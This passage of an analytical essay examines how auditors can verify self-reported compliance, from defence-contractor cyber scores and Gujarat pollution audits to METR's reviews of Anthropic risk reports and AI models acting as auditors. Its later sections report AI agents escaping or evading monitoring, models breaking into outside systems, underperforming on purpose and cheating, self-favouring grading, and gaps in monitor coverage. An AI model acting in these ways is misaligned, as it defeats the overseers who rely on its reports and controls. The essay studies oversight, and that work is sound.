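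That caution was justified. In 2019 the department's Inspector General had found that contractors did not consistently implement the requirements, according to GAO. In January 2021, for example, the contractor MORSECORP gave itself 104 points. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was −142, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. The company had failed to implement 78% of the requirements, according to Foley & Lardner's *Latest FCA Cybersecurity Settlement Shows Enforcement Remains a Priority Under Trump Administration*.

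The first score might have been an honest misreading of the requirements, although a careful company would be unlikely to make an error of 246 points. It is harder to excuse MORSECORP for leaving the 104 in the government's database until June 2023, eleven months after the consultant's warning, as Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* describes. A whistleblower had sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money. MORSECORP paid $4.6 million in 2025, though the settlement does not indicate that anyone had broken into its systems.

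Other settlements have been smaller. *CMMC is (Not) Cancelled* (Camejo, 2026) lists one of $507,144 with LOGZONE, which government assessors had scored at −170. Georgia Tech's research corporation paid $875,000 to settle allegations that included a false score for a fictitious computer environment that held none of the sensitive information the score was supposed to cover.

### How much contractors had to fear

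By April 2025 the Department of Justice had reached nine cybersecurity settlements under an initiative it announced in 2021, the two largest for $11 million each, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025). The defence department expected about 37% of its contractors, or about 74,000 companies, to need the certification level that goes with the 110 requirements, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025).

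Suppose only a tenth of them, 7,400, had overstated their scores. Even if all nine settlements had involved such companies, each company's chance of being in one would have been about 0.12%. At those odds, the penalty would have to be about $164 million to outweigh a gain of $200,000.

This estimate is rough because some cases were still secret, and contractors also had to worry about government assessors and their own customers. But even if the true chance had been ten times higher, an $11 million penalty would still have been too small. The lawsuits alone were a weak deterrent for a contractor that cared only about money.

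Many contractors seem to have been fairly honest anyway. The average self-reported score was +33 in 2025, the first year it was above zero, in an annual survey by Merrill Research for CyberSheath, a compliance firm, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox* (2026). If the companies had all been bluffing, they would not have reported scores this low. They may have felt free to admit their gaps because a low score rarely lost them a contract. If so, making the score matter more would also give them more reason to inflate it.

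In 2026 the average rose to +51, while contractors' confidence in the accuracy of their scores fell significantly. Better security or more generous scoring could explain the rise. Contractors may have lost confidence because they were paying closer attention to the requirements, since people often discover how much they have misunderstood only when they prepare for an outside assessment.

### The outside assessments that the Pentagon suspended

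The department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme in 2020 to check whether contractors met the requirements, and simplified it in 2024. Under the revised plan, companies with less sensitive information would keep assessing themselves. About 35% of all contractors would need an assessment by an accredited outside firm every three years, and only 2% could assess themselves against the full 110 requirements. Government assessors would examine the companies with the most critical information.

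An outside assessment every three years would make detection much more likely, but it would require about 23,000 assessments a year. GAO criticised the department for not documenting how it would handle a shortage of private assessors, and warned that frequent waivers could undermine the programme. By July 2026 assessors had backlogs of several months and could charge what they liked, according to Camejo, whose employer sells compliance help.

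The first phase, which required only self-assessments, began in November 2025. Outside assessments were due to start appearing in contracts on 10 November 2026, but the Department of War suspended them on 13 July. The department's *About CMMC* states that it will rely on self-assessments and "select government-led assessments" during the review. Contractors that handle the sensitive information must score themselves every three years and affirm every year that they still comply.

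The department's argument was about cost. Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements* reports that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, spoke of "prohibitive compliance costs" for small businesses. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) cites a Small Business Administration estimate that outside certification can cost a small firm about $593,800. But the department's own earlier estimates for the assessments ranged from $4,042 to $117,768, depending on the type.

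The cost of the security itself probably accounts for much of the difference. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, citing Federal News Network, describes internal summaries of 997 responses to the department's request for comments. Respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty over which information they had to protect, and some also complained about the cost of outside assessments. The government already required contractors with the sensitive information to do most of that security work. If the assessment is suspended, an honest contractor saves the assessor's fee, while one that never did the work also avoids the much larger cost of doing it.

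Small firms still had a real grievance, because large contractors often demanded outside certification from subcontractors that didn't need it. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that more than half of respondents supported the suspension. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and so has a stake in the outcome, told the department that self-assessment had already failed.

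Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that in late October a task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps, including clearer guidance and possibly a narrower restart of the outside assessments. The department had not approved any of them by the end of the month. Reporting false scores is still illegal, and Jenner & Block's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II* argues that the legal risk may grow while the government relies on self-assessment.

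### Safe Harbor and the missing penalty

The defence department could impose large penalties but seldom detected false scores. The Safe Harbor scheme had the opposite problem, since anyone with a web browser could find many of the violations. From 2000, American companies could receive personal data from the European Union if they declared each year that they followed seven privacy principles. The US Department of Commerce put them on a public list without examining their practices.

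For *The US Safe Harbor: Fact or Fiction?* (2008), the Australian consultancy Galexia checked the list of Safe Harbor members. The list had 1,597 entries, but after removing duplicates, defunct companies and lapsed certifications, Galexia counted 1,109 current members. Only 348 of them (31%) met the most basic membership requirements, such as having a public privacy policy that named an independent body to handle complaints. Another 206 companies falsely claimed on their websites to be members.

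Galexia didn't need to see how any company handled data, so at most 31% complied fully. Some of the rest may have protected data well but written poor policies, which is less serious than misusing data.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforced Safe Harbor, brought its first cases in 2009, nine years after the scheme began. It brought 39 in all, and most of the early ones concerned companies that still claimed membership after their certification had lapsed. These companies typically agreed not to make false claims again and paid no fine, because the commission generally couldn't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. With almost no penalty, a company would have had little reason to worry about making a false claim, even if it had been certain to be caught.

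The EU's highest court struck the scheme down in 2015, mainly because of American government surveillance. The court accepted that self-certification could work in principle, but held that its reliability depends on effective ways to detect and punish violations.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Outside assessments raise the chance of detection only if the assessor reports what it finds. Contractors choose and pay CMMC's outside assessors, as companies do for SOC 2 reports, so an assessor known for strictness may lose business to a more lenient one. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when this arrangement changes.

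Gujarat required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor measured the factory's emissions and reported them to the state pollution board, which could close a factory or cut off its water and electricity. The researchers randomly divided 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat into two groups. The 240 in the control group went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers and the board changed the arrangement:

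- They assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

The engineers also measured emissions at factories in the control group, where the auditors didn't expect it. The auditors there reported that 7% of factories broke the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the engineers found that 59% did. The false readings clustered just below the limit, which would not happen if they were honest mistakes.

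Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't. Auditors who worked in both groups at the same time reported more truthfully where the new arrangement applied, so at least part of the improvement came from the incentives and not from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Factories under the new arrangement also cut their actual pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The reductions came mostly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from truthful reports because the board reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

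The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't cleanly show how much each one contributed. It is also easier to remeasure a factory chimney's emissions than to recheck a past access review. Still, the experiment is unusually strong evidence because it compares randomly chosen groups and measures real behaviour as well as reports. Gujarat's pollution board adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

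A group of hospitals could copy the arrangement. Each supplier would pay a standard fee into a shared fund, the group would assign an assessor at random, and a second assessor would repeat a fifth of the checks. Suppliers might prefer this to a separate assessment for each customer. A single hospital has less influence, but it can still choose the assessor and ask for the report directly.

### What AI changes

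The chance of detection has two parts:

chance of detection = share of suppliers checked × chance that a check exposes a false answer

AI should raise the chance that a supplier is checked, because an agent can read documents or query systems for far more suppliers than a human team could. It may lower the chance that a check exposes a lie, because a dishonest supplier can use AI to produce convincing documents. Suppose a buyer's staff check 5% of suppliers and expose 80% of the liars among them. The chance of detection is 4%, so the penalty must exceed $5 million to deter a supplier who would gain $200,000 by lying. If an AI agent checks half of all suppliers and exposes 30% of the liars among them, the chance rises to 15% and the necessary penalty falls to about $1.3 million. But if good forgeries mean the agent exposes only 5% of the liars it checks, the chance is 2.5% and the penalty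 must exceed $8 million. These rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.

There is some evidence that AI has made forgery easier. AppZen, a company that checks expense claims, told the Financial Times in 2025 that AI-generated receipts made up about 14% of the fraudulent documents it found that September, compared with none the year before. But AppZen sells fraud detection, and a receipt is easier to fake than a consistent set of security records.

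The evidence on cheaper checking is less direct. In a later experiment in Gujarat, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues doubled the rate of government factory inspections and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. Inspectors found fewer extreme violators on the random visits than on the visits they chose themselves, and the board seldom punished lesser violations severely.

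A hospital that lets an agent check all 400 of its suppliers every night could have the same experience. The agent will find many small discrepancies, and if these have no consequences, suppliers will learn to ignore the checks. Many buyers lack the power to end a contract over security, but where the contract allows it, they could withhold a payment, delay a renewal or tell the supplier's other customers.

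AI may also reduce the number of people who know about a lie. Inventing a year of review records used to take several employees, any of whom might have objected or reported it. One person can now do it with a language model. That could leave the government with fewer whistleblowers, who are one of its best sources of cases. A whistleblower sued MORSECORP, for example.

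## Auditing an AI developer from its own account

Outsiders who want to know how safely an AI company works are in much the same position as the hospital group, since nearly everything they can read comes from the company. They also face a harder question than whether a software supplier closed an old account, because the developer of a very capable AI model has to argue that a catastrophe that has never happened is unlikely.

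### What an outside assessor can read

Frontier developers are the companies with the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They publish far more about their own safety than most software suppliers do.

| Document | Who writes it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer | The tests it promises to run and what it will do if a model proves dangerous |
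| System card | The developer, sometimes with results from outside testers | Tests of one model |
| Risk report | The developer | An argument about how much risk its models pose |
| Survey answers | The developer's staff | Whatever practices the rating organisation asks about |
| Regulatory filings | The developer | What a law or code requires |
| External review | An outside evaluator, using what the developer shares | Whether the developer's argument holds up |

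A safety framework, like the supplier's access policy, describes what staff are supposed to do. A system card is closer to a record of what happened. An assessor can compare the two to see whether the developer ran the tests it promised, though the developer chose the tests and wrote up the results.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that most outside assessments still rely on public information and products. An assessor can rarely tell from these exactly what conditions the developer ran a test under, or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result.

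Even a complete set of results can be interpreted in more than one way, and a reader who has only the developer's document gets only the developer's interpretation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports on a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute and Anthropic agreed that Claude Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The cause could be improved training or the models' awareness that they were being evaluated.

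A developer's survey answers are more credible when the auditor has other evidence to check them against. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measured the model's capabilities and also had OpenAI fill in an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Bluffing would have been harder than with an auditor that had run no tests, because OpenAI knew that METR had tested the model itself and a careless answer might have contradicted the results.

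### Ratings and official schemes built on self-reports

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades developers from A to F in its AI Safety Index. A panel of outside experts sets the grades using evidence the institute compiles from company publications, outside benchmarks and a survey of the companies. In the December 2025 edition, none of the eight companies scored above a C+. The benchmarks don't rely on what companies say about themselves, but the panel has little besides company statements and press reports to judge how a company monitors its own AI agents or treats whistleblowers. The index therefore rewards disclosure, which is useful, but a good mark for a policy doesn't show that the company follows it.

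The Hiroshima Process reporting scheme relies almost entirely on what companies say about themselves. In 2023 the G7 governments agreed a voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI, and in 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, began publishing companies' answers to a questionnaire about how they apply it. Twenty organisations took part in the first round. The OECD does not audit the answers. The scheme's main value is probably that the answers are public, so a former employee or a competitor can contradict them.

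The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those with the most capable models write a safety framework and a report on each model, and send both to the European Commission's AI Office. They also have to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions, such as when they can't find qualified ones.

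The AI Office can do more than read a developer's account of itself. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By mid-October the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). Their replies will also be self-reports, but the Commission can impose a large fine if they are misleading.

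California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents. They must also send the state summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law does not require an outside audit, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If the chance of detection were 10%, the expected penalty for a violation would be at most $100,000, which is tiny for such a company. Bad publicity and whistleblowers, whom the law protects, are probably stronger deterrents.

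A law that holds companies to their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints by the AI policy campaigner Nathan Calvin. One is that Anthropic supplemented its older safety policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding provisions on internal use of its models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework, saying the company needed flexibility. Another complaint is about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude models breaking into outside systems were due to a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better. An assessor who scored the letter when it arrived would have relied on an account that Anthropic soon withdrew.

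Language models already read some of this material, mostly for the people who produce it or the evaluators they invite. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section, "Claude's review of this risk assessment", in which the company's model comments on the company's argument. METR used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped it judge whether the model was deliberately underperforming and uncovered many cases of cheating. The benchmark by Marino and colleagues showed that models can also grade technical documentation for fictional systems against the AI Act.

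### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The best-documented attempt to judge an AI developer from its own account began in October 2025, when Anthropic published a pilot report on misalignment, the problem of a model acting on aims its developer did not intend. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned models contributing to a later catastrophe was very low but "not fully negligible". Anthropic released two reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one by METR.

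METR's reviews since then have often accepted the conclusion and criticised the argument for it. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the models. In a review published in May, METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

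METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a key field of research. An assessor model given only the report should have returned "not shown".

#### The August report

The next report came out in mid-August and covered February to July 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of it, notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also revised an earlier judgement about chemical and biological weapons because it had discovered a gap in a classifier, a filter meant to catch dangerous requests. Nobody had noticed the gap for eleven months, so Anthropic could not have reported it earlier, however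 honest it was, just as the supplier's sales engineer could not have mentioned the support tool.

Anthropic's case on misalignment consists of eight claims. In simplified form, a catastrophe requires a model that has harmful aims, is capable of doing serious damage covertly, and gets past the monitoring and other safeguards. Anthropic argues that each of these is unlikely:

P(catastrophe) = P(harmful aims) × P(capable, given harmful aims) × P(safeguards fail, given both)

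The result can be small because all the factors are fairly small or because one of them is tiny, and the difference matters a great deal for the next model.

#### What METR could see and what it concluded

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, gives METR's view of this argument. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, did not inspect the monitoring system or its logs, and called its review "relatively lightweight". In reviewing Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, METR (2026) had also used its own measurements of the model's capabilities. Anthropic could veto the October review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the company's review.

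METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low. It based this mainly on the models' still limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

A verdict that rests on a model's limited capabilities no longer holds once those capabilities improve, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a reviewer puts the chance of harmful aims and the chance that safeguards fail at up to 50% each, but thinks there is only a 1% chance that the model could do the damage. The risk is then at most 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.25%. If the next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough, the maximum rises to 12.5%, although nothing about its aims or the safeguards has changed.

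METR also found the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and was not confident that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. The second criticism is more serious for anyone who relies on the verdict. If Anthropic's methods would produce a verdict of "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high, that verdict has a likelihood ratio of only 1.36. It would raise a reader's confidence that the risk is low from 70% to 76%.

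The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, METR thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR lost confidence by reading more of the developer's own account, without inspecting anything itself. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since publicly describing how agents escape monitoring could help people misuse those agents. But an assessor model that graded the public report would still have overrated the monitoring.

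Anthropic deserves credit for showing METR the unflattering examples and allowing a critical review to be published. But because Anthropic had a right of veto, outsiders might not know about a review it had blocked. A published review is more informative when the evaluator can at least disclose that the company removed something.

#### More access and more redaction

METR obtained that right in its next assessment, together with far more data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research had been low in mid-July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

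Part of the difference was framing. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR found a central estimate of just under two in the private version. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. A fact check would pass "less than two" as a description of 1.97, but "about two" would have told readers more.

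However, outsiders can't follow most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

| METR's review | What METR had | What it concluded |
|---|---|---|
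| May 2026, automated research | The February report and some non-public material | Risk very low, but the report did not establish it |
| October 2026, misalignment | The internal version of the August report | Risk probably low, mainly because of limited capabilities |
| November 2026, automated research | The private version of the August report and extensive non-public data | Risk low, but the models may have crossed a warning threshold |

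METR accepted the headline rating every time. It may have been lenient, or the models may really have been low-risk. We can't tell which from the reviews, because no independent measure of the true risk exists. The reviews do show that an evaluator who reads more of the evidence finds specific problems that aren't visible from the rating alone.

### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues proposed a more demanding arrangement, which they call frontier AI auditing. Outside auditors would rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. They would have deep, secure access to non-public information and would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. They would look for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, weak information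 security, and social effects such as addiction to AI.

The proposal sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, according to how much confidence their results justify.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status according to Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company, and mainly about one system | The best of current practice and a baseline for all frontier AI |
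| AAL-2 | More non-public information, fewer of the company's statements, and a wider look at the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, across the company's systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out any deception by the company that would matter | Not yet feasible |

Auditors need more access at higher levels. This can include access to the model's internals, the training process, records of how the company uses its computing power, governance records and staff interviews. Records of computing use are especially useful because large AI systems can't run without computing power, so a company would find it harder to leave a project out of its data centre records than out of a risk report.

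On this scale, METR's October review would be at the first level at best, since the reviewers had only a document from the company. The access that Anthropic announced that month is closer to the second. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the company has started to give a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment. Anthropic has also signed a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

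#### Cost, secrecy and capacity

Auditors' salaries are a small expense for a frontier developer. If five developers each needed a team of six, that would be 30 people. Delay is a bigger problem. METR's October review came out 67 days after the report it assessed, and the November one after 83 days, by which time the developer had moved on to newer models. Waiting for each review could delay a developer by months, but if it doesn't wait, the review covers older models. Brundage and colleagues therefore want periodic deep audits combined with automated monitoring, and findings that expire when their assumptions no longer hold.

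They reply to concerns about secrecy that companies already show confidential material to financial auditors and potential buyers under strict agreements. An auditor could view the most sensitive items on site and publish a summary, while the board and some regulators receive the full report. This protects the company's secrets, but the public still has to trust the auditor, as the November redactions show.

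Finding enough auditors may be the hardest problem, because few people can judge such evidence. The Pentagon's programme for certifying contractors had backlogs of several months, even though it required a much more common skill. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and creating a body, modelled on the PCAOB, to audit the auditors. Several members of the group work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that assess AI models and would gain from demand for audits, though they also know best how much work is involved.

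METR has shown that one evaluator can compare several developers, by running a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. But in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and is too close to the people it assesses. METR itself says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

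The objection about authority seems the strongest. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but a bank can't dismiss its supervisors. The objection about independence is harder to assess. Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from owning shares in the company they assess, but don't address friendships. But METR has publicly called the company's evidence inadequate twice in one year, which a captured auditor would be less likely to do. It matters who pays the auditor, as it did in Gujarat, and who can end the arrangement.

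### An AI model as the auditor

AI auditors could ease both the shortage of people and the worry about secrets. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 481 million transcripts for further cases of its models reaching real systems during security tests. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed them. At five minutes each, people would have needed about 380 working years to read the flagged transcripts.

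A model can also read secrets without carrying them out of the building. A human evaluator remembers what she learned and may later work for a competitor. The developer could instead run the assessor model on its own computers, let it read internal messages and code, and release only the verdicts. If the rubric has 50 requirements with four possible verdicts each, the output contains at most

50 × log₂(4) = 100 bits

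which is about as much as a dozen letters of text. The developer can read all of it before it leaves. This would answer the concern behind many of the November redactions. The price is that nobody outside can check the reasons, so the public has to trust the model and whoever set it up.

#### The developer chooses what the model reads

Anthropic first scanned a smaller set of roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have had internet access. An AI agent that helped find them missed some that belonged in the set. Anthropic noticed these only while assembling files to share with METR, and found a fourth incident among them. The omission seems to have been an honest mistake, but a deliberate one would have had the same effect on any model that read the first batch.

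The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This is somewhat reassuring, but a scan that caught only half of such incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. Claude also read only the 1.9% of transcripts that the first stage flagged, so it could not have found an incident that showed none of the signs the first stage looked for.

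An outside auditor can reduce this problem by defining the full set of records before choosing what the model reads. The count of records should come from a part of the company that has other reasons to keep it accurate, such as the team that bills for computing power. Trusted hardware can show that the chosen model ran on the chosen files, but not that those files are complete. The episode also suggests that the prospect of an outside reader helps in itself, because the company found the missing transcripts while preparing them for METR.

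#### The developer may have built the model

When Claude reviews Anthropic's risk report, the company under review has trained its own reviewer. Anthropic could have unintentionally made Claude lenient towards the company, for example by training it on documents in which the company's approach looks sensible.

The clearest evidence of favouritism concerns a model's own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models such as GPT-4 could often recognise their own summaries and tended to score them above other texts. The better a model became at recognising its own work, the stronger its preference. The models are old and the task was simple, but the finding matters because developers probably use their own models to help draft their reports.

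Two models from one company can also share blind spots, as two OpenAI models did in the AI Act test. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes the same difficulty in everyday work, where AI systems seem to be improving faster at making their output look good than at the work itself. It helps to have a separate copy of the model review that output, but this has "systematic limitations".

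Whether a model favours the company that made it is a different question, and there is little direct evidence on it for risk reports. An auditor can test it with two models and two developers. Suppose developer A's model scores A's report 4.2 out of 5 and B's report 3.9, while B's model scores A's report 3.8 and B's report 4.0. Then:

favouritism = (4.2 − 3.8) − (3.9 − 4.0) = 0.5

This subtraction cancels out any difference in quality between the two reports and any general leniency in either model. The remaining 0.5 is the sum of the two models' preferences for their own makers, or 0.25 each on average. A single pair of reports could give this result by chance, so the auditor would need many pairs. The test also can't distinguish loyalty from familiarity, since a model may score its maker's report higher because it understands the vocabulary better. Swapping the company names in the reports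 and scoring them again would show how much of the effect depends on the names.

The obvious remedy is to use somebody else's model. A developer will hesitate to send its secrets to a competitor's servers, but it can run a model with public weights on its own machines. Such models are usually somewhat weaker than the best ones, which is acceptable for checking records against a clear rubric but a more serious drawback for finding the flaw in a 186-page argument.

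#### The developer can rehearse

Like a supplier, a developer can test drafts on the model that will grade them. Suppose rewording a report changes its score at random, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points on a five-point scale. The best of ten drafts will score about 0.46 points above the average draft, and the best of a hundred about 0.75 points, even though no draft contains a new fact. Companies with large computing budgets could easily test thousands.

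Using a different model for the real assessment reduces the developer's gain from tuning its wording, but doesn't eliminate it. If the two models' reactions to wording have a correlation of 0.5, the developer keeps about half of the gain. Keeping the rubric secret also helps, but is hard to justify as fair, since a company should know which standard it has to meet. It is better to publish the requirements but not reveal in advance which records the auditor will open.

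Rehearsal can do good as well as harm. A developer whose draft is repeatedly marked "not shown" for incident reporting might add the missing dates, or notice that it has no incident process and create one.

### Checking the claim that all high-risk deployments are monitored

Suppose a developer's risk report contains the sentence "All high-risk deployments are monitored." A model auditing the developer from this report alone could reasonably either believe the sentence and return "met", or return "not shown" because the developer has defined none of the important words.

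The auditor starts by asking the developer to define its terms. The developer replies that a deployment is any system in which people or other software use one of its models. A deployment is high-risk if the model can change the company's own code or open customer data without a person's approval. It is monitored if its sessions go to a second model, which flags forbidden actions for staff to review within a day. The developer adds that 12 of the 40 deployments in its register are high-risk and that all 12 are monitored. So far the auditor has only a more precise self-report. All the figures are invented.

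The auditor next checks the denominator, which is the total number of deployments. The team that allocates computing power has records of 46 deployments in July, six more than the register lists. Three of the six are test copies that nobody used. The other three are unmonitored research agents that can change the company's code. Omissions like this do happen. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, includes an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources in its list of Anthropic's disclosures.

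The auditor then applies the developer's definition to the 28 deployments on the register that were not marked high-risk. One of them meets it, a support assistant that gained access to customer data in May, after somebody had classified it as harmless. That brings the number of high-risk deployments to 16, of which 12 have a monitor.

The number of deployments may matter less than the amount of use. The 16 deployments ran 10 million sessions in July, 9 million of them in the 12 deployments with a monitor. But the monitor's log contains only 8.55 million of those 9 million, because the monitor skips sessions when it is overloaded.

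Finally, the auditor tests whether the monitor works. With the developer's permission, it plants 200 sessions that contain forbidden actions and makes sure they reach the monitor. The monitor flags 140, and staff open 120 of those alerts within a day.

| What "monitored" could mean | Result |
|---|---|
| The high-risk deployment has a monitor | 12 of 16 (75%) |
| The session took place in a deployment with a monitor | 90% |
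| The monitor received the session | 85.5% |
| The monitor flagged a planted action that reached it | 70% |
| Staff reviewed a planted action that reached the monitor within a day | 60% |

If forbidden actions are equally common in all sessions, staff would review about 51% of these actions in time (0.855 × 0.60). The real share could be lower, since an employee or AI agent trying to avoid notice would do better in the deployments without a monitor. The planted actions may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones.

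A developer's statement about itself can differ from what a later investigation finds. In March 2026, OpenAI stated that less than 0.1% of its coding-agent traffic was outside its monitor's coverage, but Rein and Kaufman (2026) later estimated in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* that on the order of 10% of eligible internal traffic probably went unmonitored from May to July, as Bot Mutiny reports. The two figures cover different months and use different definitions of coverage, so OpenAI's figure may have been accurate at the time.

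An AI auditor could do much of this work. It could compare the register with the computing records, apply the definition to all 46 deployments every night and write the planted sessions. People would still have to decide which records count as complete, obtain them from someone other than the monitoring team, and agree with the developer on what the auditor may publish. The published finding might read:

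> In July 2026 the developer monitored 12 of the 16 deployments that met its own definition of high-risk. Its monitor received about 86% of the sessions in those 16 deployments. In a test with 200 planted violations that reached the monitor, it flagged 70%, and staff reviewed 60% within the promised day. We obtained the list of deployments from computing records and did not look for systems that run outside the company's data centres.

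## When the respondent is an AI model

An auditor can also question the developer's model. The auditor might ask how often the model would switch off a monitor that blocked its task, or whether it would hide a failed test. The answers are also self-reports, and they take almost no effort to collect, but a model may lack knowledge that a company has.

When the hospital's supplier gave a misleading answer, the engineer who reviewed the access list could have corrected it, because she knew which systems she had covered. A language model usually starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones. Without that record, it has to answer from what it learned in training, and people wrote most of its training text before the model existed. It can therefore describe itself wrongly without hiding anything, and threatening it with a penalty wouldn't give it any records to check.

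Training also shapes what a model says about itself. A developer that trains a model to sound careful and helpful may also teach it to call itself careful and helpful, whether or not it behaves that way. But an auditor can check a model's answers more easily than a company's, by putting the model in the situation in question, hundreds of times if necessary, and counting how often it does what it said it would.

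### Comparing stated and measured behaviour

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested nine models on nine evaluations of behaviour such as lying under pressure, blackmail and demographic bias. They tested three of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. In one evaluation, a model answered multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects, and the user then insisted that a different answer was right. Blandfort and Pawar measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer in each subject and asked it to predict those rates. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject.

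They scored the predictions by their correlation with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means the predictions are no help in telling which situations are worse.

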